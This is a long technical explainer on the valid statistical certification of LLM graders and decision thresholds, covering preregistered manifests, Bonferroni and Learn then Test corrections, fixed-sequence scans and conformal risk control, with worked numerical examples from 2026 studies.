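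Several of these systems guarantee a minimum accuracy with a stated failure probability, δ. Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues (2026), in *ACTIS*, tested four of them on 42 benchmarks, with 1,000 trials per setting. They called a guarantee unsound only if its failure rate exceeded δ by more than chance could explain. With δ at 5% and an accuracy target of 95%, LOTUS's guarantee was unsound on 90.5% of the benchmarks and ScaleDoc's on 64.3%. BARGAIN and the researchers' own system, ACTIS, had no unsound results.

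Results often fell far short of the target. LOTUS offers guarantees on both precision (the share of accepted records that match) and recall (the share of matching records that are accepted). At the 95% target, the lower of the two was typically 60%, and 19% in the worst case. ScaleDoc offers a guarantee on a combined measure of the two, which typically came very close to the target, at 94.5%, but fell to 9% in the worst case.

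The unsound systems sent few records to the strong model partly because of their errors. On one set of court documents, even someone who knew every label would have had to send 44.5% of the records to reach the 95% target. LOTUS sent 22.3%, too few to meet the target. ACTIS met it but sent 80.2%.

Marchant and colleagues found several likely causes in the papers and code. Both failing systems choose among many thresholds without a proper correction. In LOTUS, the margin of error also shrinks to zero when all the top-scoring records in the sample are positive. ScaleDoc's released code never uses δ. The researchers did not work out how much each flaw contributed, so the systems' failure rates do not measure the effect of selection alone. Approximations alone can also make a system unsound. ACTIS corrects for its choice of thresholds, but without its small-sample safeguards it was unsound in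 3.6% of scenarios at δ = 5%.

*Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) isolates the choice of threshold better. The system looks for the passages needed to answer a question, and a score predicts whether it has found them all. If the score is below a threshold, the system declines to answer. The simplest method picks the lowest threshold that keeps the failure rate among answered questions within a target on the tuning data.

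Bacellar randomly split 1,000 questions in half 2,000 times, fitted the score and set the threshold on one half, and measured failures on the other. The simple rule missed its target in 56% of splits when the target was 30%, and in 67% when it was 15%. It missed by more than 2 percentage points in 30% to 46% of splits.

Much of this error would occur without any selection, because a rule that aims exactly at its target, with no safety margin, misses it about half the time. The excess over 50%, which runs from 6 to 17 points, is a better guide to the harm done by choosing the threshold and fitting the score on the same questions. A rule with a safety margin and a correction for the search missed its target in only 4% to 7% of splits, with 10% allowed. However, it answered fewer questions at the 30% target, 64% instead of 80%. At the 20% target, it found no acceptable threshold in 60% of splits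 and answered no questions in those splits.

### Is reuse negligible?

Zeng and colleagues make the main case for tuning on the calibration set. The designers of RAPS recommended choosing its settings on a separate set of labels, but Zeng and colleagues argue that their findings make this unnecessary. Labels are often scarce, and splitting them leaves fewer for each task. Wu and colleagues take the opposite view and use separate sets of labels for tuning and calibration. Liu, Jung and colleagues (2025) do the same in *SpeedCP*, although their conformal method has only two smoothing settings to tune.

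The case for reuse depends on having few tuned parameters, many labels, and nobody choosing settings to get a flattering result. The number of parameters is a poor guide to the size of the error. The privacy audits tuned only one threshold and still produced false bounds at up to four times the allowed rate. ConfTr's bias on ImageNet fell from 21.3% to 0.02% when the class ranking was held fixed, although it still retrained the same layer. In Chopra's study, one model's coverage on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, fell from 88% to 64% because the same adjustment ran for more rounds.

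The purpose of the tuning explains more. Temperature scaling adjusts probabilities to match the labels, and any change in coverage is a side effect. An auditor who picks the threshold with the highest bound is selecting on the number that will be reported, so luck always pushes that number up. Even an honest auditor who follows this rule makes the choice an adversary would make. Purpose isn't the whole explanation, since RAPS can be tuned for small prediction sets and still showed little bias. Its candidate settings probably give such similar scores that choosing among them has little effect.

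More labels reliably reduce the average error. Leeflang and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues, and Chopra all found this, though 5,000 labels were still too few for the 2,000 parameters of vector scaling on ImageNet. Failure rates can rise with more labels, as they did in the simulated privacy audits.

Whether the effect of reuse is negligible therefore depends on what was guaranteed. Someone who wants prediction sets that are right about 90% of the time can accept 89.9%. A company that has promised a failure probability of 5% can't rely on that figure, because a small average loss of coverage doesn't show how often a certificate will be false.

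To measure the bias in its own case the way Zeng and colleagues did, the company would need a second set of labels for comparison. With two sets, it could tune on one and calibrate on the other, and the original guarantee would apply.

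## Writing down the choices before the labels are seen

Separate labels protect a certificate only if the company has settled everything else before it opens them. It can do this by writing a manifest, a finite list of its candidates and the rules for testing and choosing between them. People may mark the answers long before the company writes the manifest, as long as nobody working on the grader has seen the marks or any result computed from them.

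### A manifest for the 20 graders

The 20 candidates in this example are all the combinations of two prompts, two score functions and five thresholds. Besides its 100 marked answers, the company has 300 older marked answers and 2,000 recent unmarked ones.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chosen grader's error rate is at most 10% on the population below. |
| Population | The assistant's answers to factual questions in English in October. |
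| Sampling | 100 answers drawn at random, at most one per question. |
| Model | Exact version identifier, date of access, software version, temperature 0. |
| Feature map | Probabilities of "True" and "False" after prompt 1 or prompt 2 (full texts attached); length of the answer in words. |
| Score functions | S1: the probability of "True" divided by the sum of both probabilities. S2: a logistic regression on S1 and length. |
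| Fitted parameters | The three coefficients of S2 for each prompt, fitted to the 300 older answers by minimising log loss. |
| Thresholds | For each prompt and score function, the highest scores that mark at least 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the 2,000 unmarked answers correct. |
| Loss | One error for each verdict that differs from the label. No other measure affects the choice. |
| Limits | α = 10%, δ = 5%. |
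| Test | Exact binomial test of all 20 candidates on the same 100 answers. A candidate passes with at most 2 errors. |
| Choice | The passing candidate with the fewest errors. If several tie, the cheapest to run, then the first on the numbered list. |
| Score equal to the threshold | The grader marks the answer correct. |
| Labels | Two people mark each answer and a third settles disagreements. A label still missing or disputed counts as an error for every candidate. |
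| Unreadable model output | Counts as an error. |
| Exclusions | None after the draw. |
| Stopping | One test, after all 100 labels are in. |
| No candidate passes | People go on marking the answers. A new attempt needs new labels. |

The pass mark is 2 errors rather than 4 because the company divides δ equally among the 20 candidates, which leaves 0.25% for each. A grader with a true error rate of 10% has a 0.19% chance of making 2 or fewer errors and a 0.78% chance of making 3 or fewer.

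### The reasons for the entries

A certificate covers only the population from which the sample came. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves a strict version of this for filters that select documents for review and discard the rest. People usually label only the selected documents, but the filter's users want to know how many relevant ones it discarded. If every discarded document were relevant, the analyst would still see the same labels, so no method that relies on those labels can rule this out. Similarly, if the company's 100 answers had all passed some earlier check, they would put no limit on errors among the answers that failed it.

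Each question contributes only one answer because the binomial test needs independent cases, and a grader tends to repeat its mistake on the same question. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, keep all outputs for one query on the same side of a data split, so that near-copies do not appear on both sides. *SafeRestore* (2026), on restoring industrial images, assigns each image to tuning or certification by a fixed rule applied to its identifier, so that nobody can reshuffle the split until the result looks good.

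Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, asks for the exact model identifier, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4". She also wants the date of access, because providers may change a model's behaviour without changing its name, and the prompts word for word, because small changes in wording can change the answers.

Features need the same precision. *Unanimously Wrong* defined 34 features in a registry before evaluation. One group of features depends on the conclusion of a model's written explanation, so the researchers fixed a rule for finding it. From the last five sentences, the rule keeps up to three that contain one of nine cues, such as "therefore" or "most likely". If none do, it keeps the final sentence. The researchers preferred this to asking a language model for the conclusion, partly because they could freeze a simple rule before looking at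 any explanations.

The manifest also names the data used to fit each parameter, so readers can check that none of the 300 older answers is among the 100. Some parameters need no fitting. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) lists every quantity in its method, including a penalty on large coefficients that the researchers set to 1.0 and never tuned because they had too few data points to tune it well.

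The test must be written down along with α and δ, because several valid tests may share the same limits. Akter and colleagues have two ways of computing their bounds, and they point out that anyone who picks the tighter one after seeing the data has to count both as candidates. The order of testing also matters in some methods. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests thresholds in sequence and stops at the first failure, so a different order could certify a different threshold. The company tests all 20 candidates and needs only a rule for choosing among those that pass. Ties are likely, since a passing candidate can have only 0, 1 or 2 errors.

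Disputed labels can decide the result. Suppose the company tests a single grader on 100 answers, and it makes 3 errors and has 3 other answers with disputed labels. The grader passes if the company drops the disputed answers, leaving 3 errors in 97, but fails if the company counts them as errors, making 6 in 100. Counting them as errors is safer because it can only raise the error count. *What Should We Remove?* (2026), on finding test questions that have leaked into training data, counts every "uncertain" label as an error. This rule is severe for the company's 20 candidates, because three unresolved labels would fail them all, so it needs clear marking instructions.

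A plan can allow exclusions if it states the rule and limits the claim to what remains. *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?* (2026), a study of learned models of physical systems, drops calibration points whose score is more than ten times the median. In the version of the model that the certificate relies on, this rule removed at most 2.3% of the points in any run. The certificate covers only the region that remains.

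If the plan has no entry for the case where no candidate passes, the company will be tempted to relax its limit. Several entries are reasonable. *What Should We Remove?* commits the researchers to reporting the failure. *RubricWorld* (2026), which revises a language-model grader's marking instructions in rounds, keeps the current instructions. *Resolution-Aware Experimental Design under Partial Identifiability* (2026) falls back on a setting already known to be safe, and in *Unanimously Wrong* the system declines to answer. *Predicted Class Correction* includes "no correction" in the list of candidates.

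### Values and rules

Some entries in the manifest are values, such as α = 10%. Others are rules, such as the entry for thresholds, which gives the method for computing numbers the company may not know yet.

Split conformal prediction sets its threshold by a rule of this kind. The requested error level fixes the threshold's rank among the calibration scores, as *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) notes, so the company would write "the 91st smallest score". The threshold's value, 0.7 in the earlier example, depends on the labels, but the company has still declared the threshold in advance because anyone who applied the rule to the same labels would get the same value.

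Rules can cover whole stages of a study. In Vaccaro's example, a researcher plans to adjust the difficulty of a task after a pilot. The researcher might plan to lengthen the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and to switch to harder questions if it is above 90%.

Declaring a rule before seeing the labels does not make it valid. In the earlier example, the rule "keep the candidate with the fewest errors and apply the ordinary binomial test to it" certified a bad grader 38% of the time. The conformal rule is valid because the proof about ranks accounts for computing the threshold from the labels.

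*What Should We Remove?* declares a rule between these two. Before seeing any labels, the researchers fixed five thresholds, from 0.80 to 0.98, and committed to using the lowest one at which at least 90% of the flagged pairs in the calibration data were real matches. This stops them from picking a threshold by its results on held-out data. But the rule has no safety margin, so it does not guarantee 90% on new pairs, and they need the held-out labels to measure what it achieves. Bacellar's simplest retrieval rule had the same weakness and missed its target in more than half of all splits.

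### What unlabelled data may decide

The company sets its thresholds using 2,000 unmarked answers that are separate from the 100 in the test, so the thresholds are constants in the test.

The company could even take its thresholds from the scores of the 100 answers if the grader judged only the answers that score above a threshold, because the error count above each threshold would still be binomial. The proof in *Unanimously Wrong* assumes independent draws from one population and treats as known both the threshold and which answers score above it. For those answers, this adds only the condition that their scores are above the threshold, and every other condition concerns the remaining answers. The binomial test therefore keeps its error limit for every value the threshold could have taken, and so on average too. When there are several thresholds, the researchers divide δ among them.

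The test must count only answers that score strictly above the threshold. If the threshold is the score of the 61st answer, that answer is not a random draw from the answers above it, so the test leaves it out.

Akter and colleagues justify a similar grid differently and get a weaker result. They computed 20 thresholds from the scores of 480 responses, without using the labels, and then treated those 480 responses as the whole population. The thresholds are constants given that population, so the original theorem applies, but the guarantee covers only fresh draws from the same 480 responses and doesn't extend to new responses.

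Some researchers prefer to build the grid from cases that are not used for certification. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), on questions about medical images, repeated its certifications with thresholds taken from 10% or 20% of the certification questions. It used only the confidence scores from those questions, not their labels, and certified on the rest. Among the small certificates, one that had covered 3.6% of answers disappeared, and another fell from 6.8% to 2.7%. The paper notes that a hospital could avoid losing certification questions by building the grid from unlabelled questions, as the company does here.

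*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) defines a label-free monitor as one in which every fitted number, including the alert threshold, comes from trusted successful runs alone. The paper's label-free monitor watches AI agents for tasks that fail without any error message. It measures how far an agent's internal activations lie from their average over the trusted runs, and it can add other signals with equal weight. It raises an alert when a run scores above the 90th percentile of the trusted runs' scores, so the threshold is again set by a rule.

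The proof is that the averages, spreads and percentile depend only on the trusted runs, and the weights are constants. Even one small adjustment to the weights to separate failures from successes would break the definition. In this case, tuning them would have gained almost nothing, since a failed run outscored a successful one 86.2% of the time with tuned weights and 85.9% with equal ones.

The "label-free" monitor still depends on outcome labels, because someone has to know that the trusted runs succeeded. Naagarajan and Streif also use activations from the network's last layer, which did best when they compared layers, and that comparison needs failure labels. If the comparison guided their choice of layer, labels influenced the monitor in a way the proof does not cover. A manifest should therefore list design choices as well as fitted numbers.

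Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's audit theorem shows how labelled and unlabelled data can work together. Suppose a filter discards 80% of a collection. People check 300 of the discarded documents, drawn at random, and none is relevant. With δ at 5%, the share of relevant documents among the discarded ones is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 1.0%. Relevant documents that the filter missed therefore make up at most 0.8 × 1.0% = 0.8% of the collection. The 80% needs no labels, because the company can run the filter on every document. (If only 2% of the collection is relevant, the filter could still have missed 40% of what mattered.)

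The theorem assumes that the analyst fixes the filter, or a finite family of filters, before anyone examines the audit labels. Each checked document then has the same chance of being relevant, and the count is binomial. If the auditors found 5 relevant documents among the 300 and the analyst then widened the filter to select those 5, a recount would show no misses, regardless of what the filter had missed elsewhere. The audit rule must also be fixed in advance, but it may use the filter's output to determine which documents the auditors sample.

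### The scoring rule

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, each predict ten events, of which nine occur. A gives every event a probability of 65%. B gives 99% to each of the nine that occur and 99.9% to the one that does not.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Events called correctly (above 50% counts as "yes") | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.153 | 0.100 |
| Log loss (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.70 |

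The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. A's score is (9 × 0.35² + 0.65²)/10, or about 0.153. Almost all of B's score comes from its one miss, which adds 0.999²/10, or about 0.100. B has the lower, better score because a single miss adds at most 1 before averaging and B's forecasts for the other nine events are nearly perfect.

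Log loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. B gave 0.1% to the outcome of the last event, which adds 6.9 to the total before averaging, while A's miss adds only 1.05. The penalty has no upper limit, so one very confident mistake can outweigh nine good forecasts.

A and B tie on plain accuracy, but Brier score and log loss rank them in opposite orders. Both scores are reasonable choices, since each rewards forecasters for stating what they really believe. Someone who would risk a lot on a forecast of 99.9% has reason to prefer log loss. But anyone who chooses between the two after seeing the results can choose whether A or B wins.

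Naming log loss as the scoring rule doesn't fully specify the calculation, because many programs first cap extreme probabilities to avoid infinite penalties. The cap belongs in the manifest too, since it can change the winner. With a cap at 99%, the penalty for B's miss is 4.6 instead of 6.9, B's log loss falls to 0.47, and B wins by both rules.

Only the error count matters for the company's certificate, so the company could switch from log loss to the Brier score when fitting S2 to the 300 older answers without harming the test on the 100. But a published claim that S2 gives better probabilities than S1 could depend on the scoring rule. Vaccaro notes that researchers can preregister loss functions, evaluation metrics and decision thresholds just as well as p-values.

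### Common gaps

Vague wording makes choices seem settled when they are still open. "We will exclude ambiguous questions" lets the company decide what is ambiguous after it has seen the errors. Vaccaro simulated an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. She ran 2,430 versions, which differed in model, prompt, treatment of outliers and three other respects. The effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and a plan that promised only to "test for anchoring in language models" would have allowed all of them. The company can check its own wording by giving two people the manifest and some invented labels and seeing whether they reach the same verdict.

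A grid can be too coarse to contain a good setting. Language models often give scores close to 1. If 90% of answers score above 0.95, thresholds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 all mark those answers correct, so the five candidates are nearly equivalent. The company avoids this by spacing its thresholds according to the share of answers they mark correct. *Unanimously Wrong* spaces its 20 thresholds in a similar way, from the top 5% of scores to all of them. A poor grid doesn't invalidate the certificate, but it may leave a good grader uncertified.

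The opposite mistake is to list everything. Five models, 20 prompts and 20 thresholds make 2,000 candidates. Without a correction, writing down such a list restricts the company hardly more than having no list. If the company divides δ equally among the candidates, none can pass a test on 100 answers, even if it makes no errors. The fixed set of 885 settings in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* had a milder form of this problem and certified poorly.

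Software can change a candidate without anyone editing the manifest. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, describe a language model whose configuration file did not match its stored weights. Older versions of vLLM, a program for running language models, followed the configuration file and silently ignored some of the weights. The version they used loads those weights, so the same files gave two different models. They also note that the standard scoring program for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, picks a random option when an answer is empty, so some blanks count as correct.

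Unreadable answers can distort a comparison even without a lucky guess. The work that led to Xu and Chen's studies found an apparent improvement in a small model, but it came from answers that were unreadable under the starting configuration, usually because the model ran out of tokens. In a later check, that configuration produced no readable answer to any of 556 questions.

If the provider updates the model after certification, unlabelled data can be used to bound the increase in its error rate. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the fact that two models with the same verdict on a case are both right or both wrong. An update that changes at most 1% of verdicts can therefore raise the error rate by at most 1 percentage point. A certified limit of 10% would become 11%, and the failure probabilities of the two checks would be added together. The user fixes the tolerance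 and the confidence level first, and can then stop the check at any time without losing the guarantee. In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels. The argument fails for measures such as the Brier score, which can change while every verdict stays the same.

### Amendments

The company can amend its manifest as often as it likes before anyone sees the labels. Suppose it looks at the unmarked answers and then adds a sixth threshold for each prompt and score function. That makes 24 candidates, and the pass mark stays at 2 errors because it drops to 1 only with more than 25 candidates.

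A useful amendment records what its writers knew when they made it. Xu and Chen state in their addenda which results they had already seen. Vaccaro also asks for the history of pilot tests, such as how many prompts a researcher tried before choosing one. For the company, that history would show whether any pilot test had used the 100 answers.

Changing the risk limit has a different effect once the labels are open. Akter and colleagues registered a main risk limit of 10% and a second of 20%. Neither produced a certificate on RAGTruth, a set of AI-written answers that people had checked for unsupported claims. The researchers then tried 30%, and without privacy protection the method issued a certificate in all 200 trials on one of the dataset's tasks. They kept the failures as their main result and labelled the 30% analysis exploratory.

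In the last of their four preregistered studies, Xu and Chen had promised to record fingerprints of the exact prompts before the first replication run, but did not. They therefore reported everything in that study as descriptive. The lapse may not have changed any result, but it removed a planned check that the prompts had stayed the same.

Labels can influence an amendment even if its writer never sees individual labels. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that learning only that a candidate failed gives some information about where the misses are. If the company hears only that all 20 graders failed and writes a 21st in response, it can no longer use the 100 answers to certify the new grader, though it can still use them as tuning data for the next attempt.

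## Selecting among declared candidates with a valid correction

The company's manifest sets a pass mark of 2 errors for its 20 candidates, although a grader tested alone could pass with 4. With the stricter mark, the company can test all 20 on the same 100 answers and choose freely among those that pass, while keeping the chance of certifying a bad grader within its 5% limit. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) sets out the general method, which works for any finite list of settings and for many measures of error.

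### Learn then Test

The method starts from a system that someone has already trained and a list of m candidate settings for it.

1. Give each candidate the null hypothesis that its risk is above α. Risk here means the average loss over the whole population, which for the company is the grader's true error rate.
2. Compute a p-value for each candidate from the labels. If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value must have at most a 5% chance of being 5% or lower, at most a 1% chance of being 1% or lower, and so on. For error counts, the exact binomial test supplies it: 4 errors in 100 give a p-value of 2.4%.
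3. Reject null hypotheses by a rule that keeps the chance of rejecting even one true null hypothesis at or below δ. Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate.
4. Certify every candidate whose null hypothesis was rejected, and use whichever of them is most convenient.

The simplest rule for step 3 is the Bonferroni correction, which certifies a candidate if its p-value is at most δ/m. Farzaneh and Simeone also give the following proof. Suppose b of the m candidates are bad. Each has at most a δ/m chance of passing, so by the union bound, the chance that any bad candidate passes is at most b × δ/m. This is at most δ because b cannot exceed m.

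The proof holds however the candidates' errors are related, so it covers 20 graders that fail on mostly the same questions. For the company, δ/m is 0.25%, which sets the mark at 2 errors. If all 20 graders have a true error rate of 10% and err independently, the correction reduces the chance of a wrong certificate from 38% to 3.8%. If they all make identical errors, the chance with the correction is 0.19%, so the correction is far stricter than necessary.

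With probability at least 1 − δ, all the certified candidates are within the limit, so the company can choose the one with the fewest errors, the cheapest, or the one its engineers prefer, and it can use the same 100 labels to decide. But it can't report the chosen grader's figures as if it had tested only that grader. After 2 errors in 100, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 9.7% when corrected for 20 candidates, compared with 6.2% for a grader tested alone.

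A certificate also doesn't show that the company has found its best grader. Suppose one of the 20 has a true error rate of 2%, the other 19 have 5%, and their errors are independent. The best grader has a 32% chance of making more than 2 errors and failing. In about 29% of draws, it fails while at least one of the others passes, so the company ends up with a grader that has a 5% error rate instead of 2%. The certificate is still true, since 5% is within the limit.

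Some losses are fractions, such as the share of claims in an answer that have no source, and the binomial test doesn't apply to them. Farzaneh and Simeone describe a p-value for any loss between 0 and 1, based on Hoeffding's inequality:

p = exp(−2n(α − R̂)²) when the average observed loss R̂ is below α, and 1 otherwise.

The Hoeffding p-value is easy to compute but weak. With a loss limit of 10%, an average loss of 4% over 100 answers gives a p-value of 49%, and even a loss of zero gives 13.5%, so no candidate could pass at δ = 5%. Angelopoulos and colleagues combine two sharper inequalities, which gives 6.4% for the same average loss of 4%. All of these p-values are valid, but a weaker one needs more labels to pass the same candidate.

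### The cost of a longer list

If a candidate makes no errors on n answers, its p-value is (1 − α)ⁿ. It passes the Bonferroni test when this is at most δ/m, so the smallest number of labels that can certify anything is

n = ln(m/δ) / −ln(1 − α), rounded up.

| Candidates on the list | Labels needed if the winner makes no errors (α = 10%, δ = 5%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29 |
| 20 | 57 |
| 1,000 | 94 |
| 1,000,000 | 160 |

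The number of extra correct answers needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Each extra correct answer multiplies the p-value by 0.9, so a list ten times as long requires about 22 more.

The correction also makes real graders, which make some errors, less likely to pass. With 100 labels, a grader with a true error rate of 2% passes 95% of the time if the company tests it alone and 68% of the time on a list of 20. For a grader with a 5% error rate, the chance falls from 44% to 12%. With another 31 labels, a grader on the list could again make 4 errors and pass, so the company might do better to buy those labels than to spend a long time deciding which candidates to drop.

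The list must be finite, because dividing δ equally among infinitely many candidates would leave each with zero. It must also be fixed before anyone sees the labels. If the company writes a 21st grader after reading the errors, dividing δ by 21 doesn't correct for the addition, because a grader written to avoid those errors will pass almost every time, however badly it does on new answers.

Infinite lists of candidates can also be handled if they are simple enough. A threshold on a single score can take any value, but it can split 100 answers into "above" and "below" in at most 101 ways. By contrast, the lookup grader described earlier, which memorises the marked answers, belongs to a family that can produce all 2^100 patterns of right and wrong. When the number of patterns grows slowly with the number of cases, statisticians can prove a uniform bound, an upper limit on the risk that holds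 for every candidate at once.

Angelopoulos and colleagues derived such a bound but found it of little practical use, so a coarse finite grid is usually better. In a simulation with 5,000 cases, 1,000 settings and a risk limit of 20%, the bound certified none of the settings, while Bonferroni and fixed-sequence testing each certified some. For one type of error, the researchers estimate that the bound remains very conservative until there are around 100,000 labelled cases.

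### Fixed-sequence testing

A company that has a good idea of which candidates are promising can avoid dividing δ. It writes down the candidates in order, most promising first, and tests each in turn at the full level δ. It stops at the first one that fails and certifies all those before it.

This is valid because the procedure can certify a bad candidate only if the first bad candidate in the order passes its test. If that candidate fails, testing ends. One fixed candidate has at most a δ chance of passing a test it should fail, so the chance of certifying any bad candidate is also at most δ, however many there are further down the order.

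Suppose the company ranks its 20 candidates by how well they did on the 300 older answers, and the first six make 1, 2, 4, 4, 6 and 3 errors on the 100 answers.

| Position | Errors in 100 | Fixed sequence (mark: 4 errors) | Bonferroni with 20 candidates (mark: 2 errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | 2 | Passes | Passes |
| 3 | 4 | Passes | Fails |
| 4 | 4 | Passes | Fails |
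| 5 | 6 | Fails, and testing stops | Fails |
| 6 | 3 | Not tested | Fails |

Fixed-sequence testing certifies four graders here and Bonferroni certifies two. Fixed-sequence testing misses the sixth grader, which made fewer errors than the third and fourth but came after one that failed. If the list had only six candidates, Bonferroni's threshold would be 3 errors and it would certify the sixth grader, so neither method always certifies more graders.

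Moving the sixth grader ahead of the fifth after seeing the results would invalidate the guarantee, because the same reasoning would justify sorting all 20 by their errors. The sorted sequence would pass every grader with 4 errors or fewer, just as if the company had tested each one at the full level with no correction. With 20 independent graders at a true error rate of 10%, the chance of certifying at least one would go back up to 38%, from 2.4% with the order fixed beforehand. The proof no longer holds because the labels now determine which bad candidate comes first, and sorting brings forward the one that made the fewest errors by chance.

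A poor order doesn't break the guarantee, but it can prevent good candidates from being certified. If the company puts a bad grader first, it will almost always certify none, even if the other 19 are excellent. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore let the procedure start at several declared positions, with δ divided among the starts instead of among the candidates. If the company had declared a second start at position 6, each start would have had 2.5%. A grader with four errors still passes at that level, so the company would have certified the first four graders and the sixth. With four starts, a grader could have made at most 3 errors and still passed.

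Learn then Test adapts a more flexible scheme from clinical trials, due to Bretz and colleagues, in which every candidate receives a declared share of δ. When a candidate passes, its share moves to others along routes fixed in advance. In one test, the scheme set two thresholds together, one for rejecting unfamiliar images and one for the size of the prediction sets on the rest, using 8,000 calibration images to choose among about a million pairs. With δ at 10%, it missed its limits in 10% of random splits, so it used the full failure rate it was allowed. Bonferroni usually leaves much of that allowance unused.

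### Scanning thresholds in the wrong direction

Thresholds have a natural order, so they suit fixed-sequence testing. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured what happens when a scan ignores the stopping rule. They audited two typed decision models, which take a question with a list of options and return a probability for each. Software can act on the top option when its probability is above a threshold and pass the case to a person when it is below. The developer promises that the automatic decisions are right at least 95% or 99% of the time.

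Brom and Weigang compared three ways of setting the threshold:

- The point rule takes the lowest threshold at which the observed accuracy meets the target.
- Learn then Test starts at the highest threshold with enough cases to test, works down, and stops at the first failure.
- The ascending scan requires nearly the same statistical evidence as Learn then Test, but it takes the lowest threshold that passes, even if a higher one failed.

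On the company's six graders, an ascending scan would have skipped over the failure at position 5 and chosen the sixth.

The ascending scan and Learn then Test choose the same threshold exactly when no passing threshold lies below a failing one. If both use the exact binomial test, the ascending scan can violate its guarantee only if Learn then Test does too or the two disagree, so the probability of a violation is at most δ plus the probability of disagreement. A developer can check whether the two scans agree on its own labels, but it can't observe how often they would disagree on other samples, and agreement on one sample does not prove that the threshold is good.

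Across 24 combinations of model, target and sample size, the scans disagreed in 0% to 60% of simulated calibration samples, depending on the combination. Most disagreements did little harm. The dangerous disagreements occurred when the ascending scan selected a much lower threshold and automated many more cases. In three combinations where this happened, the guarantee failed in 17% to 98% of the samples where the scans disagreed.

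The audit covered 190 evaluations whose calibration and test cases came from the same collection. The guarantee counts as met in an evaluation if it clearly failed in no more than 5% of samples.

| Model | Evaluations | Kept by point rule | Kept by ascending scan | Kept by Learn then Test | Automatic decisions per 1,000 (point, ascending, Learn then Test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 18 | 5 | 18 | 18 | 659, 494, 478 |
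| Laya as released | 82 | 5 | 78 | 82 | 277, 162, 89 |
| Laya fine-tuned | 90 | 32 | 87 | 90 | 737, 686, 652 |

The point rule clearly exceeded the promised failure probability in 147 evaluations, the ascending scan in one, and Learn then Test in none. The ascending scan also automated more decisions than Learn then Test in 128 evaluations and fewer in none. Someone who needs good average behaviour could reasonably prefer the ascending scan, but there is no proof that it keeps the failure probability within a promised 5%.

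Even the proof for Learn then Test does not strictly cover these runs, because Brom and Weigang took the candidate thresholds from the calibration items and, for Laya, also fitted a temperature on the calibration labels. They therefore call the guarantee approximate. It held in all 190 evaluations, but failed in two of six cases when they applied the thresholds to about 3,000 new items in each of two languages. In the worse case, the model's accuracy was 96.5% on the new items instead of 97.5%, and a guarantee of 99% failed in 30% of samples. No correction for the number of candidates prevents such failures, because all these methods assume that new items resemble the labelled ones.

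### When the risk can only fall

Some losses never increase when the threshold is raised. Suppose the company's loss is the share of all answers that are false approvals, meaning wrong answers that the grader marks correct. Raising the threshold can only remove approvals, so this share cannot rise.

A single test then covers every threshold, including those between grid points. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at each setting and picks the lowest setting where the bound is below α both there and at every higher setting. Let t be the threshold at which the true share of false approvals is exactly α. If the procedure picks a threshold below t, the bound at t must be below α, even though the true risk there equals α. The probability of this is at most δ because t is fixed, though unknown.

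The company wants the lowest threshold with at most 4 false approvals in 100, so it sets the threshold just above the score of the fifth-highest-scoring wrong answer. The same argument applies as for fixed-sequence testing that starts from the highest, safest threshold. But here, stopping at the first failure can't miss a lower threshold that would have passed, because lowering the threshold never reduces the number of false approvals.

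The document filters of Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari have a similar structure. A filter may combine several detectors, and adding another can only reduce the share of relevant documents it misses, but gives people more to read. An analyst who fixes the order of the detectors in advance can test all the resulting filters on one audit sample, without correcting for the number of filters, and choose the smallest one that passes.

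Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2022, also uses losses that can only fall as the threshold gets stricter, but its guarantee is weaker. It limits the risk to α only on average over calibration sets, as split conformal prediction does for coverage. The rule adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. With k false approvals among 100 answers, it requires (k + 1)/101 ≤ 10%, which permits 9 false approvals instead of 4. The chosen threshold then has a 45% chance of a true rate of false approvals above 10%, the same as for split conformal prediction with 100 cases.

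Sometimes users want to see the trade-off before they commit to a limit. *Data-Adaptive Tradeoffs among Multiple Risks in Distribution-Free Prediction* (2024) allows this for losses that can only fall, with bounds that hold at every threshold at once. The user may pick any threshold after looking at the curve, and the bound at that threshold becomes the certified limit. One standard such bound, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, adds 12.2 percentage points at every threshold with 100 labels and δ at 5%. Four false approvals would then give a limit of 16.2%, compared with 8.9% for a threshold fixed in advance. With 1,000 labels, the margin shrinks to 3.9 points.

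Raising the threshold can increase some risks. The grader's total error rate can rise because a stricter grader rejects more correct answers. The error rate among approved answers can rise too. If the grader approves 60 answers at one threshold, 3 of them wrong, and 40 at a higher threshold, with the same 3 wrong, the rate rises from 5% to 7.5%. In Bacellar's retrieval tests, the observed failure rate among answered questions rose at 19 of 100 steps up the threshold scale on one benchmark and at 51 of 100 on another.

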